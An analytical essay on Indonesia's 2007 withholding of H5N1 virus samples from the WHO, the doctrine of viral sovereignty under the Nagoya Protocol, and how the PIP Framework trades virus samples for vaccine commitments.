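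Indonesia sent three specimens to Tokyo in May 2007 and three to the CDC in August, a WHO spokesman said in Scoop's *Improvements In Flu Surveillance Goal Of Meeting*. Heymann said that the first three contained no living virus, but an Indonesian official denied in WATTAgNet that the specimens were unusable. Laboratories isolated virus from at least one of the six. Some later histories give the wrong date for the resumption of sharing, including the National Academies' *The Development of the PIP Framework* (2019), which puts it in March 2007 in a footnote.

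Last-minute negotiations at the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, produced a resolution on the dispute on 23 May. The text appears in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness* (2008). Members recognised the "sovereign right of States over their biological resources" and urged one another to keep sharing viruses promptly. They asked Chan to set up an international vaccine stockpile, work out how poorer countries could get pandemic vaccine at affordable prices, and have a working group draft standard terms for sharing.

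Indonesia and other developing countries had wanted the WHO to supply vaccine makers only with the source country's consent. They got part of this, since anyone who wanted a virus for purposes outside the network's agreed tasks would have to ask the laboratory that supplied it. But the Assembly also asked for arrangements that would give all flu vaccine makers full access to pandemic vaccine viruses in an international emergency, when a source country's consent would matter most. CIDRAP News (2007) reported that the US health secretary, Mike Leavitt, welcomed the resolution as confirming that countries must keep sharing, while Heymann conceded that the agreement was voluntary.

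Officials from 23 countries met in Singapore that summer and failed to agree on the terms. Heymann then said that Indonesia was "putting the public health security of the whole world at risk", CIDRAP News reported in August. In November about 100 member states met in Geneva. In an interim statement, they acknowledged "a breakdown of trust", promised a system for tracking every shared H5N1 virus, and committed to keep sharing in the meantime, "consistent with national laws and regulations". That phrase let Indonesia keep applying its own conditions.

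Indonesia insisted on a material transfer agreement, a contract that limits what the recipient of a sample may do with it. It sent some samples in February 2008, but a month later a senior official said that full sharing would have to wait for a new global system, according to a Reuters report reproduced in *Indonesia sharing virus samples on case* (2008). By then 105 of Indonesia's 129 known bird flu patients had died. In May the country agreed to put genetic sequences into GISAID, a new database whose users must consult the contributor before they publish or patent anything based on the data. Irwin (2010), in *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*, found that Indonesia shared no flu samples in 2009, even from that year's swine flu pandemic. Talks on virus sharing lasted until 2011, when the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which links virus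 sharing to vaccines and payments.

### Checking the three complaints

Indonesia's best-documented complaint concerns consent. In March 2005 guidance, the WHO promised "no further distribution of viruses/specimens" outside its reference laboratories without the originating country's permission. It also said that those laboratories would ask permission before publishing results. Third World Network's *Sharing of Avian Influenza Viruses*, a briefing by an advocacy group that supported Indonesia, quotes the guidance alongside a WHO notice from March 2006. In that notice, the WHO invited companies to request a vaccine strain that the CDC had developed from A/Indonesia/5/2005, a virus taken from an Indonesian patient. By November 2006, the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur had a $117.9 million contract to produce vaccine against the Indonesian strain for the US government's stockpile, using seed virus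 from the CDC.

The WHO did not deny this. Heymann said in February 2007 that several manufacturers had used the Indonesian strain, and the WHO (2008) later counted 292 institutions that had received at least one of its H5N1 vaccine viruses. A government reading the 2005 guidance would reasonably have expected to be asked before companies received the strain, even though a defender of the WHO could argue that the guidance covered viruses and specimens, not an engineered strain derived from them. Supplying vaccine makers was also one of the reasons the network existed.

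The complaint about vaccine supply was also sound. In October 2006 the WHO estimated that the world's factories could make 350 million doses of ordinary three-strain flu vaccine a year, or 500 million in an emergency. The emergency output would equal 1.5 billion doses against a single pandemic strain. If each person needed two doses, as Third World Network expected, that would cover 750 million of the world's more than six billion people. Rich countries had already arranged to be supplied first. Switzerland, for example, had ordered eight million doses of an H5N1 vaccine, one for each resident, and had paid for priority access to a later pandemic vaccine.

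Supari had seen the same thing happen with Tamiflu, an antiviral drug. In 2005 she found money to buy the drug but could not get any, because countries without a single human case were stockpiling it. Australia and Thailand helped from their own supplies. Makarim Wibisono, an Indonesian negotiator, recalls in the National Academies proceedings that the manufacturer quoted a two-year wait. The claim that Indonesia could not afford the vaccines is harder to check. Elbe reports that companies offered them at commercial rates, which the government thought too high for a population of more than 220 million, but does not give the price. American regulators approved their first H5N1 vaccine only in April 2007, so the argument was mostly about future supply.

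Patents are the weakest of the three complaints as a reason for Indonesia to stop sharing when it did. Some companies and laboratories had tried to patent inventions based on shared viruses. Hawaii Biotech's application claimed genetic sequences from A/Indonesia/5/2005, and American government agencies had applied for a patent on vaccines containing genes from the same virus, as Third World Network discovered. But the first application became public in February 2007 and the second that September, both after Indonesia had stopped sharing.

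WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, found relatively few patent applications directed specifically at H5N1 and very few granted patents. Edward Hammond, who defended Indonesia in an article for the campaign group GRAIN, counted one international patent application for a flu vaccine that named H5N1 in its claims before 2006, five in 2006 and eleven in 2007. These findings are compatible because the numbers were small but rising fast. Patents might have made vaccines more expensive later, but in 2007 the main limit on supply was the number of factories.

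Hammond also says that Indonesia never claimed intellectual property in any virus and that journalists got this backwards. That seems too generous to Indonesia. Fidler cites a *Financial Times* article from February 2007 in which the head of Indonesia's health research institute said the government had withheld samples to keep control of intellectual property rights in the deadliest strain.

### What each side could do without a deal

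Supari described her reasoning in a book, *It's Time for the World to Change*, which Elbe quotes at length. "I had nothing," she wrote. "My country is not a superpower." She was happy to learn that the Indonesian strain was more virulent than others, and so more valuable for making vaccines, because it meant "bargaining power!" Supari later withdrew the English translation, saying it was inaccurate, so the exact words may not be hers, though they are broadly consistent with her actions.

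To keep that power, Indonesia had to stop the virus from leaving by other routes. On 14 February 2007 the ministry ordered the hospitals that treated bird flu patients to send specimens only to its own laboratory. But most hospitals in the network of NAMRU-2, an American navy laboratory in Jakarta, were still giving it samples at the end of that month. Indonesia shut the laboratory out in 2008. It could do nothing about viruses that had already left, and other countries had plenty of H5N1 as well. Only one of the 13 viruses the WHO had picked for vaccine development by January 2008 came from Indonesia. Manufacturers could therefore make an H5N1 vaccine without new Indonesian samples. Indonesia's real control was over up-to-date knowledge of how the virus was changing there.

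Indonesia's outside option was weaker than the headlines about Baxter suggested. The company did not depend on Indonesia, because it already had a vaccine in clinical trials, based on a Vietnamese strain that it had received free through the WHO. But Indonesia also had little to lose by staying out of the WHO system. It expected to be near the back of the queue for vaccines in a pandemic, whether or not it had shared samples. Heymann warned that Indonesians would suffer first because vaccines would not match their strains, but the mismatch would matter only if Indonesians could get the vaccines.

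The WHO could offer technical help, money from donors and promises, but it had no vaccine factories and could not order companies to sell to anyone. Indonesia most wanted vaccines, and the companies that made them had richer customers. When an Indonesian delegation asked the WHO for a stockpile, officials said the organisation had no process for supplying drugs directly to countries. In March 2007 the United States and Japan put up $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine factories and a stockpile, but *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* says this made no difference to the stand-off.

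The American government cared more about the precedent than about the Indonesian samples. Leavitt accepted that access to vaccines and the sharing of samples were both legitimate issues, but rejected the link between them that Supari wanted. He wrote in 2008 that "there will be no end to the demands" if countries can charge for viruses. Whichever principle won would govern flu viruses for decades, and Fearon's model predicts long delays in such a situation.

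Both governments tried to strengthen their positions with legal arguments. The United States said withholding viruses would violate the revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007. Indonesia answered that the regulations required countries to share information about an outbreak but did not mention samples. Fidler thought each reading had support and neither government wanted a definitive answer, because either might lose.

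Elbe thinks that fear of a pandemic helped cause the dispute. Western governments had begun to treat bird flu as a threat to national security, which set off a rush for drugs and vaccines in which poorer countries were bound to lose out. The same fear made the viruses in Indonesia much more valuable to those governments. Elbe warns against generalising from one case, and Indonesian politics also contributed to the dispute. But it is a case in which higher stakes gave the parties more to bargain over.

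### What the refusal cost

The clearest recorded harm is confusion over the number of cases. In late February 2007 the health ministry counted 85 cases and 65 deaths, while the WHO and NAMRU-2 counted 81 and 63. NAMRU-2 had its own samples from two of the four disputed patients, which suggested that one had ordinary flu and the other was not infected. It had no samples from the remaining two, who had died. Even four disputed cases matter, because a handful of doubtful cases might be the only warning at the start of a pandemic.

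Foreign laboratories also lost most of their ability to monitor the virus in Indonesia, receiving only six specimens from there in 2007. Nobody seems to have measured how much this set back vaccine development or the tracking of drug resistance.

There is no sign that the refusal caused more Indonesians to catch bird flu. CIDRAP News' *Reports examine high H5N1 death rate in Indonesia* describes a health ministry report that gives an average of five cases a month from September 2005 to May 2007 and three a month for the rest of 2007. These figures are weak evidence about the refusal either way, because sending virus samples to Atlanta does not reduce people's contact with sick chickens. The benefit of sharing was being ready if the virus began to spread between people.

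No H5N1 pandemic followed, so nobody can know how much harm the refusal would have done in one. Vaccine production is slow, so losing a few weeks over samples could have led to many deaths. But the older strains might have been close enough for a vaccine to work, or Indonesia might have relented at the first sign of spread. The absence of a pandemic doesn't show that the risk Heymann warned about was small. The effects of Indonesia's remedy are uncertain too. The European disease control agency warned that transfer agreements or a need for the source country's permission could seriously delay new vaccines, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO group to tackle H5N1 virus-sharing dispute*.

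The refusal also led to reforms. Experts had known for years that poor countries would get little pandemic vaccine, but the WHO's members agreed to set up a vaccine stockpile and a system for tracking virus samples only after Indonesia withheld its viruses.

### Money, ownership or broken trust

Many countries had the same grievances as Indonesia, but no other country formally refused to share samples. A Thai official told the WHO's executive board in January 2007 that poor countries sent their viruses to rich ones, and that when the pandemic came "they survive and we die", but Thailand kept sharing its samples. The WHO had also offered companies strains from Vietnamese patients, yet Vietnam was still trying to send samples in August 2007. China did withhold samples for a time, but its complaint was that Western scientists were taking the credit. Supari said in May 2008 that 112 non-aligned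 countries backed her (CIDRAP News, *Indonesia claims wide support for virus-sharing stance*, 2008), but none of them followed her example.

Part of the explanation must therefore be specific to Indonesia. It had the most deaths and a strain that others wanted, and its minister, Supari, was willing to use the strain as leverage. Some Indonesian officials told the researcher Paul Forster that she was diverting attention from other failures, and others pointed out that standing up to the West was popular. Supari also accused the United States of using virus samples to develop biological weapons, a charge that Elbe calls outlandish. If she believed it, she had a reason to withhold samples however much vaccine Indonesia was offered.

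Even so, access to vaccines was probably the main issue. Sedyaningsih and colleagues present it as the essential reason for the decision, and Indonesia raised it throughout the talks. But supplying vaccine would not have ended the dispute. By Supari's own account, in February 2007 the WHO offered her a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed, and she refused because she wanted the vaccine as a right and not as charity.

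Indonesia's refusal was partly an attempt to get a better deal, but it also made sense for a government that had stopped believing the WHO. The WHO had not followed its own 2005 guidance and had then removed it from its website, so its promises of vaccine in a future pandemic gave little assurance. Ownership offered a way around this problem, because a country that owned its viruses could attach enforceable terms to each one. Indonesia borrowed the argument from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty written mainly to protect plants, animals and other natural resources. The ownership claim looks less like a cause of the refusal than a tool for getting a better deal and commitments Indonesia could trust.

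Access to vaccines was a stronger motive for Indonesia's refusal than broken trust, but broken trust did more to prolong the dispute. If the WHO's laboratories had asked permission in 2006, Indonesia would still have faced the same vaccine shortage, but it might have complained and kept sharing samples, as Thailand did.

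## National ownership claims over viruses

Indonesia's claim to own its viruses outlasted its dispute with the WHO. Under the old custom, countries sent flu samples abroad before any argument about rewards, so foreign laboratories still had the virus if the argument went badly. *Viral sovereignty*, the claim that a state owns viruses found on its territory and may set terms for them, reverses this order. The state keeps the sample until both sides agree, and the recipient goes without it until then. Fidler noted in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, written in 2007 during the dispute, that when possession is "cloaked in the principle of sovereignty", those who need the property have to bargain for it.

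### A treaty written for plants and animals

The claim rests on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments signed at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. It has 196 parties, though the United States has never joined. In *Sharing Pathogen Sequence Data for Global Scientific Research under the Nagoya Protocol*, Reichman, Ribeiro and colleagues describe the convention as poorer countries' response to an old inequality, in which scientists from richer countries freely took genetic resources that could become commercial products.

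Under the convention, each government decides who may use the genetic resources in its territory. A user needs the country's *prior informed consent*, which is permission given in advance by a government that knows the intended use. The two sides must also reach *mutually agreed terms*, which usually give the country something in return. This exchange is called *access and benefit-sharing*. Rourke (2020), in *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, explains the economic idea behind it. A country gains little from protecting a forest if anyone can take its plants for free, but it has a reason to protect the forest if it can charge for them.

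In 2010, governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty that sets out the details. It took effect in October 2014 and had 142 parties by 2025. It lists benefits that a country might ask for, including access fees, royalties and joint ownership of patents. Each user normally negotiates separately with each country. Strobeyko's *When science meets sovereignty* cites European users who reported costs of €500 to €10,000 per negotiation, up to 500 hours of staff time and waits of up to three years.

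Lawyers disagree about whether the convention should apply to viruses. It defines genetic material as anything of "plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains functional units of heredity, and flu viruses have genes. Rourke therefore considers viruses clearly covered, but doubts that they should be. Fidler argues that they are not covered, because the convention was meant to help countries conserve and profit from resources they had looked after. H5N1 had invaded Indonesia, and the aim was to get rid of it. Its value to humanity came from laboratories sharing it widely. When the convention's parties discussed bird flu, they treated it as a threat to wildlife.

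Fidler is persuasive about the convention's purpose, but its text better supports Rourke's reading. In 1995 the parties declared that human genetic resources were outside the convention, although these also fit its definition, but they made no such exception for pathogens. *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*, written after the COVID-19 pandemic began, reported that no court had yet interpreted any provision of the Nagoya Protocol. In practice, national law matters more than the treaty's purpose. A country can include viruses in its own access rules, and a foreign laboratory that wants a sample has to follow them.

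In emergencies, the protocol requires governments to "pay due regard" to threats to human health and allows them to consider the need for fast access and fast sharing of benefits. A government can therefore decide more quickly, but its consent is still required.

### Samples, or only information

Another treaty could have limited these rights by requiring states to share samples. The obvious candidate was the International Health Regulations, the binding WHO rules that governments revised in 2005. Article 6 requires a state to give the WHO "public health information" about any event that might become an international emergency. The United States and Indonesia disagreed about whether this information included virus samples.

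One argument that the International Health Regulations cover virus samples is that the WHO cannot properly assess a new flu strain without the virus. A duty to share only information would leave it unable to do its job. In May 2006 the World Health Assembly asked members to start applying the relevant rules early and to send "relevant biological materials" to the WHO's collaborating centres. A year later Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, said that countries withholding bird flu viruses would fail to meet the regulations.

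Fidler also sets out the case against a duty to share samples. Article 6 lists what a state must report, such as laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths, but does not mention samples. Article 46, on transport, refers separately to "biological substances" and makes the duty to help move them subject to national law. A January 2004 draft required states to hand over samples only after a suspected deliberate release of a biological, chemical or radioactive agent, and the negotiators dropped even that requirement. The 2006 resolution asked for both information and materials, which suggests that "information" was not meant to include materials.

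The second reading is stronger. The negotiators knew that some countries had failed to share samples of SARS and H5N1, yet they didn't require countries to share them. Rourke adds that governments would not have needed to negotiate the PIP Framework of 2011 if the regulations had solved the problem. A country must therefore tell the WHO that it has found a dangerous virus, but it doesn't have to share samples. Rules on AI incidents could leave a similar gap, since a company can report a failure without letting outsiders examine the model.

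### Whether the 2011 settlement made the claim a norm

The preamble to the PIP Framework recognises the sovereign right of states over their biological resources. Rourke argues that the WHO thereby turned one government's contested claim into a general legal norm. A 2016 review of the framework recommended recognising it as a specialised agreement under the Nagoya Protocol. Such an agreement replaces the protocol's usual rules only for the resources it covers, which implies that those rules still apply to every other pathogen, including seasonal flu.

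Rourke's main worry is that a government has the strongest reason to hold out during an emergency, because control over a virus is worth most when the most lives are at stake. This is the unfavourable case in the bargaining model, where a greater danger also increases the amount in dispute. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, expressed a similar concern in a speech quoted in The Medical Republic's *What is pathogen sovereignty?*, saying that "we've woken up a bit late" to the fact that a virus becomes the property of the country where it appears.

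But Rourke's own history suggests 2011 was less of a turning point than this implies. Governments were controlling samples before any of them cited the convention. In 2003, Taiwanese epidemiologists asked the WHO for Chinese SARS samples that it already had and were reportedly told to ask Beijing. In 2004, Japanese scientists complained of delays in getting flu viruses from South Korea. *Nature* reported in May 2005 that the WHO had not seen data on H5N1 from Asian poultry for nearly eight months, and that affected countries were failing or refusing to share human samples. The WHO denied that any country was refusing.

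The PIP Framework's 2011 wording on sovereign rights was already in the Assembly's 2007 resolution, and governments had adopted the Nagoya Protocol the year before the framework. The framework confirmed the norm more than it created it. But because of the framework, the WHO missed a chance to seek an exemption for all pathogens during emergencies, which Rourke thinks it should have sought in 2007. Rourke concedes that a United Nations agency could hardly have asked its members to give up some of their sovereignty. An exemption that gave poorer countries nothing in return would also have ignored their complaint.

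That complaint is the best defence of viral sovereignty. According to the National Academies' *Pathogen Sharing for Influenza Vaccine Production* (2022), sovereignty is one of the few means poorer countries have of getting fairer access to vaccines. They are likely to resist giving it up after watching rich countries secure COVID-19 vaccines first. Strobeyko connects the claim with decolonisation, when newly independent states asserted permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. India's Permanent Mission to the UN objected that a WHO review of the Nagoya Protocol focused on laws that slow pathogen sharing and neglected how countries share the benefits.

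Poorer countries have a real grievance, but owning a virus is an unreliable source of bargaining power. The country that has the virus may not be a poor one, and its ownership gives it bargaining power only while it is the main source. COVID-19 spread so fast and so widely that governments paid little attention to the Nagoya Protocol. Ownership gave poorer countries almost no bargaining power, and rich countries still got the vaccines first.

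### Delays to seasonal flu vaccines

In 2016 the WHO was fairly hopeful about the Nagoya Protocol. A study by its secretariat found opportunities among the protocol's effects on the response to infectious disease, according to a summary by PAHO (2023), the WHO's office for the Americas. Within three years there were reports of delays in sharing seasonal flu viruses, which the PIP Framework does not cover.

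GISAID's *Report on the Public Health Implications of Nagoya Protocol, 13 May 2019* (2019) gives some of the most specific accounts. GISAID runs a database of flu sequences and opposed using the protocol as a model for pathogens, so it was not neutral. Rockman and Laurie's *Understanding the Implications of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Recommendations* (2025) describes two other delays from a vaccine company's point of view. The first three rows below come from GISAID, and the last two from Rockman and Laurie.

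| What was late | Length of delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from national centres in Southeast Asia and South America, late 2018 | Too late for the meeting that chose the vaccine strains | Conflict with new national access laws |
| A vaccine virus under French law | 3 months before it could go to manufacturers | French access law |
| A vaccine virus in Switzerland | 3 weeks | Confusion about who had to do what under Swiss access law |
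| One strain for the southern hemisphere's 2018 vaccine | 7 weeks until a replacement vaccine virus was ready | The first vaccine virus grew too poorly |
| One strain for the northern hemisphere's 2019–20 vaccine | 4 weeks, from 22 February to 22 March 2019 | Late choice of strain |

The Swiss delay shows that virus sharing can stall even when nobody is demanding anything in return. Swiss law required neither consent nor a benefit-sharing deal, but it was unclear who counted as the "user" of the virus and whether the law covered seasonal flu. The three-week delay was long for a production schedule of about six months.

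Ownership claims may not explain every delay, including the one in the last row. GISAID mentions a 30-day delay in choosing a strain immediately after the French and Swiss cases, and a reader could easily mistake this delay for another effect of the protocol. It is almost certainly the early 2019 delay that Rockman and Laurie describe without mentioning access laws. They attribute such delays to late changes in which viruses are circulating or to the lack of a suitable vaccine virus.

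Other evidence supports GISAID's general point. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Board Sceptical On Changes To Global Flu Framework* describes two cases reported to the WHO's executive board. In one, a country had added requirements for sharing seasonal flu viruses. In the other, officials asked companies to notify the authorities before selling any product that contained the virus. IFPMA (2019), the drug industry's international association, said some countries had delayed or stopped sharing because of their access laws. IFPMA also has an interest in the matter, since its members want free access to viruses. But ASIL's *International Sharing of Human Pathogens to Promote Global Health Security* reports that the WHO has expressed concern about late vaccine strains, and the National Academies concluded that the protocol had forced the choice of alternative strains for some vaccines.

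How much harm this did is unknown. The National Academies repeat an industry figure of six to nine months for delays in getting flu samples, much longer than any delay in the table. None of these accounts estimates how many vaccine doses were lost or how many more people fell ill. An alternative strain may work nearly as well as the first choice or much worse.

Animal vaccines are a more extreme example. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* cites a manufacturer of foot-and-mouth vaccine that said it knew of no company that had ever completed an access agreement for the virus in countries that had begun to apply such laws, despite repeated attempts.

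Many delays in sharing samples have more ordinary causes. Governments and other organisations surveyed for a 2021 WHO report complained of unclear rules and slow negotiations, but also of customs clearance, language barriers and a shortage of couriers qualified to carry dangerous samples. Scientists may hold samples back for fear of losing credit for their work, and governments may do so for fear of the economic damage if their country is named as the source of an outbreak.

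### MERS, Ebola, Zika and H7N9

Rourke presents four outbreaks as sequels to Indonesia's claim, but ownership played a different part in each.

Zika is the best example of an access law stopping the sharing of virus samples. On 1 February 2016 the WHO declared an international emergency over the virus, which it suspected of causing birth defects. Within days, journalists reported that Brazil, at the centre of the outbreak, was not sharing enough samples. Brazil's new Biodiversity Law, which was meant to give the country bargaining power, had taken effect on 17 November 2015. The head of a state research institute said that sending samples abroad would be a crime until the government worked out how to apply the law. Foreign scientists used viruses from earlier outbreaks or obtained Brazilian samples secretly. Rourke's account gives no sign that Brazil was demanding anything in return for samples,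 so the law had stopped the exchange before any bargaining began.

China's refusal to share H7N9, a bird flu that emerged there in March 2013, lasted longer. In August 2018 the *New York Times* reported that China had withheld samples from the American CDC for more than a year, and another report said that British scientists could not get them either. The PIP Framework covered the virus but has no penalty for countries that fail to share. Rourke rightly calls the refusal an exercise of sovereign control, but that does not explain why China refused. Relations with the United States were deteriorating at the time. According to *Viral Sovereignty or Sequence Etiquette?*, on several occasions when China refused to ship flu viruses, its laboratories freely shared the genetic sequences. If China had been holding out for better terms, it would probably have withheld the sequences too.

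The MERS coronavirus, which can cause severe pneumonia, had already left Saudi Arabia when the dispute over it began. In 2012 Mohammed Ali Zaki, a microbiologist at a hospital in Jeddah, sent a patient's specimen to the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, apparently without the Saudi health ministry's consent. Scientists there identified the virus and, with Zaki, soon applied for a patent on its sequence. Saudi officials were furious, and Chan took their side in May 2013. Saudi Arabia reportedly refused to share samples and rejected foreign help, but it had not explicitly claimed viral sovereignty when Fidler wrote about the dispute that year. Rourke suggests that the poorly coordinated response cost lives. That may be true, but Rourke offers no evidence linking particular deaths to missing samples.

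During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, foreign organisations ran 22 temporary laboratories to test patients. When the epidemic waned, they destroyed some samples and took others home, in some cases allegedly without the affected countries' knowledge. At a WHO meeting in August 2015, countries in the region insisted that all the samples were their property and that nobody should destroy them without permission. According to the meeting's report, returning some of them might be impractical. The ownership claim delayed nothing during the emergency, but it could make these governments more careful about letting samples leave in the next epidemic.

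### When the sequence is already online

A virus's genetic sequence is the order of the chemical letters in its genes, and a laboratory can send it as a computer file. In 2006 a sequence was a poor substitute for the virus, but it is now a much better one. The WHO's collaborating centres send sequences to companies that use insect cells to make a single flu protein, and mRNA vaccines, like those against COVID-19, are also made from a sequence. Once the sequence is online, a country can withhold its sample and still lose much of its bargaining power.

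Flu virus samples still have some of their value. Rockman and Laurie report that manufacturers still produce 89 percent of seasonal flu vaccine in eggs, which requires whole virus, and laboratories still test how well antibodies recognise new strains.

Most sequences end up in three linked public databases in the United States, Britain and Japan. Anyone can download the sequences anonymously, and the databases don't let contributors restrict their use. According to a study Strobeyko cites, tracking every use would be technically infeasible. Strobeyko reads the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Nagoya Protocol as covering only physical samples, so a company that downloads a sequence may owe the country of origin nothing.

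Many governments have responded by extending their own laws. A law firm working for the drug industry counted at least 100 access laws around the world, of which 39 applied or probably applied to pathogen sequences. Another review, which counted only positions written into law or policy, found 22 countries with one on sequences. Strobeyko examined the laws of 14 countries:

- Malawi's guidelines cover sequence data "in any format".
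- Namibia requires a permit for gene sequences, with penalties of up to ten years in prison.
- Brazil lets companies use sequences first but charges them 1 percent of net revenue from products based on its genetic heritage, or 0.1 percent for small firms.
- Uruguay offers a simpler permit during health emergencies.

Australia, Japan and the European Union have chosen not to restrict access to sequences.

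Some governments have also claimed ownership of facts about outbreaks. After the Ebola epidemic, participants at a WHO meeting in September 2015 agreed that epidemiological data "belong to the countries where they are generated", but that countries should normally share them. A later statement of principles replaced the reference to ownership with a request that others respect the originating country's legitimate needs. Claims to own data blur the distinction between samples and information, which had protected at least some sharing under the International Health Regulations.

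States have also tried collective solutions. The World Health Assembly closed a gap in the PIP Framework that could have let laboratories pass information about flu viruses to companies with no obligation to share benefits, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development*. In November 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity set up the Cali Fund and invited large companies that benefit from sequence data of any kind to contribute 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. Companies don't have to trace each sequence to its source. But the decision is not binding, and the money is likely to go mainly to conservation, not vaccines. Separate talks on sequences continue under the WHO's Pandemic Agreement.

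Until governments agree on common rules, a country will find it hard to enforce a claim over virus sequences against a company abroad. If a similar virus has appeared in a country that asks for nothing in return, the company can use that one instead.

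## Trading virus samples for vaccines by contract

The PIP Framework, which settled the flu dispute in 2011, keeps countries from undercutting one another. Governments share samples with the WHO's flu network on the same terms, and the WHO bargains with companies for all of them. The current edition, WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), covers only flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, such as H5N1.

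### Two contracts and a yearly payment

A national flu centre that finds such a virus sends it to one of the WHO's laboratories. A standard contract covers transfers between laboratories in the network. Governments also consent to the WHO passing their samples on to outsiders, such as drug companies and universities, which must sign a different contract with the WHO to receive them. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes an exchange in which companies get viruses from the WHO and give it vaccines and treatments in return.

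The contract with outsiders sets the price. In the 2011 text, which WHO published as an annex to the framework, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs had to choose at least two of these six commitments:

- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO;
- reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments;
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices;
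- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- grant licences of this kind without charging royalties.

The WHO could negotiate either vaccine share between 5 and 20 percent. Both apply to "real time" production, so the WHO should get its share as the vaccine leaves the factory, not after richer customers get theirs. But the 2011 terms didn't require any company to choose vaccines, and one that made both vaccines and antivirals could have met them by promising only antivirals. Makers of other products, such as test kits, had to choose one commitment from a different list. Universities only had to consider offering something.

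A public online system records where each virus goes. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, shipments carry a notice that recipients must sign a contract in exchange for using the virus. A company may therefore receive the virus before it has made any commitment.

Companies that use the flu network also pay the WHO a combined $28 million a year, according to its *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. Most of the other benefits arrive only in a pandemic, but this money comes every year. It helps countries prepare, pays for the office that runs the framework and provides an emergency reserve.

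WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* gives these totals, as of December 2025:

| What the framework has produced | Total |
|---|---|
| Cash from companies | $350 million |
| Countries supported | 86 |
| Contracts with outsiders | More than 100 |
| Pandemic vaccine promised | About 11 percent of future production |
| Antiviral treatments promised | Up to 5 million courses |
| Test kits promised | 250,000 |

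Only 15 of the 93 contracts in an undated and apparently older WHO count are with makers of vaccines or antivirals. Another 76 are with academic and research institutions, which don't have to provide any benefits, although 29 have offered to, mostly in the form of training.

The vaccine total matters most. If the world's factories made four billion doses in the first year of a flu pandemic, 11 percent would be 440 million doses. At two doses each, that would protect 220 million people, or less than 3 percent of the world's population. This could cover the health workers of every poor country, with plenty left over for people at high risk. It is far more than Indonesia could count on in 2007, but still well short of the equal access that many developing countries wanted.

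### Whether the vaccines would arrive

Countries supply virus samples first and receive vaccines later, if at all. Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, analysed how both contracts would work in a pandemic. She found that they secure the WHO's access to viruses and companies' access to samples, but may not deliver vaccines and other benefits to the countries that supplied the viruses.

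The main reason is that those countries have no contract with the companies. Suppose Vietnam shares a new flu virus, a company makes a vaccine from it, and the company then sells its entire output to richer customers. Vietnam cannot take the company to arbitration, because the contract is between the company and the WHO. The WHO could, but the 2011 text left the two parties to agree on the conditions of arbitration, the governing law and the liability rules. Even a quick ruling might come after the first wave of infections. The contract also doesn't bind the government of the country where the vaccine is made, which might ban exports until its own citizens have had their doses.

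*Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* adds that the WHO has been a weaker intermediary than negotiators expected because it has little to threaten companies with. It can withhold future viruses, but a company that already has the pandemic strain doesn't need another one until the pandemic is over.

The 2009 swine flu pandemic is the closest thing to a test of the framework, although it came first. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* recounts that affected countries shared the new virus with the WHO without any promise of benefits. Talks on a framework were already under way, but they failed after the virus had begun to spread. Developing countries wanted binding terms, and developed countries opposed them. According to at least one news report, developed countries feared losing the ability to place advance orders for vaccine. The pandemic did not bring the two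 sides together, and it may even have made rich countries less willing to compromise, since they had got both the virus and the first vaccines without conceding anything.

Those who call the framework a success mostly cite what it does between pandemics. On the WHO's anniversary page, Farida Al Hosani, who heads a disease elimination institute, praises it for paying to build health systems without waiting for a pandemic. Egypt's drug regulator credits it with helping the agency reach a high international standard, and Hugo López-Gatell, a Mexican health official, calls it a "pristine example" of putting access and benefits on an equal footing. *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* cites an expert review which found, after five years, that the framework had made the world's ability to respond to a flu pandemic more predictable.

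The WHO chose the anniversary quotations itself, and some come from agencies that received the money. But the quotations don't really conflict with Rourke's finding. The yearly payments have arrived and have improved laboratories. The vaccine promises remain untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. López-Gatell's claim about equal footing is the hardest to defend, since countries have already handed over viruses but have not yet received the promised vaccines.

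Even Rourke's finding overstates how well the contracts secure access to viruses. They govern a sample once a country has sent it, but they cannot make a country send one, as China's refusal to share H7N9 showed. *Navigating the policy landscape* notes that genetic sequences fall outside the framework's definition of biological materials, so the contracts that cover the viruses do not cover their sequences.

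### COVID-19 and the agreement of 2025

Because the framework covers only flu, it gave the WHO no claim on COVID-19 vaccines. Rich countries had ordered large quantities before the trials ended. Poor countries had to wait behind them, as Indonesia had predicted in 2007. By the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with roughly three in four in high-income countries.

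This experience led to a new treaty. Governments opened talks in 2021 and missed their first deadline, in May 2024, after nine rounds, according to GHTC's *Pandemic Agreement* (2025), a briefing from a coalition that promotes health research. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025.

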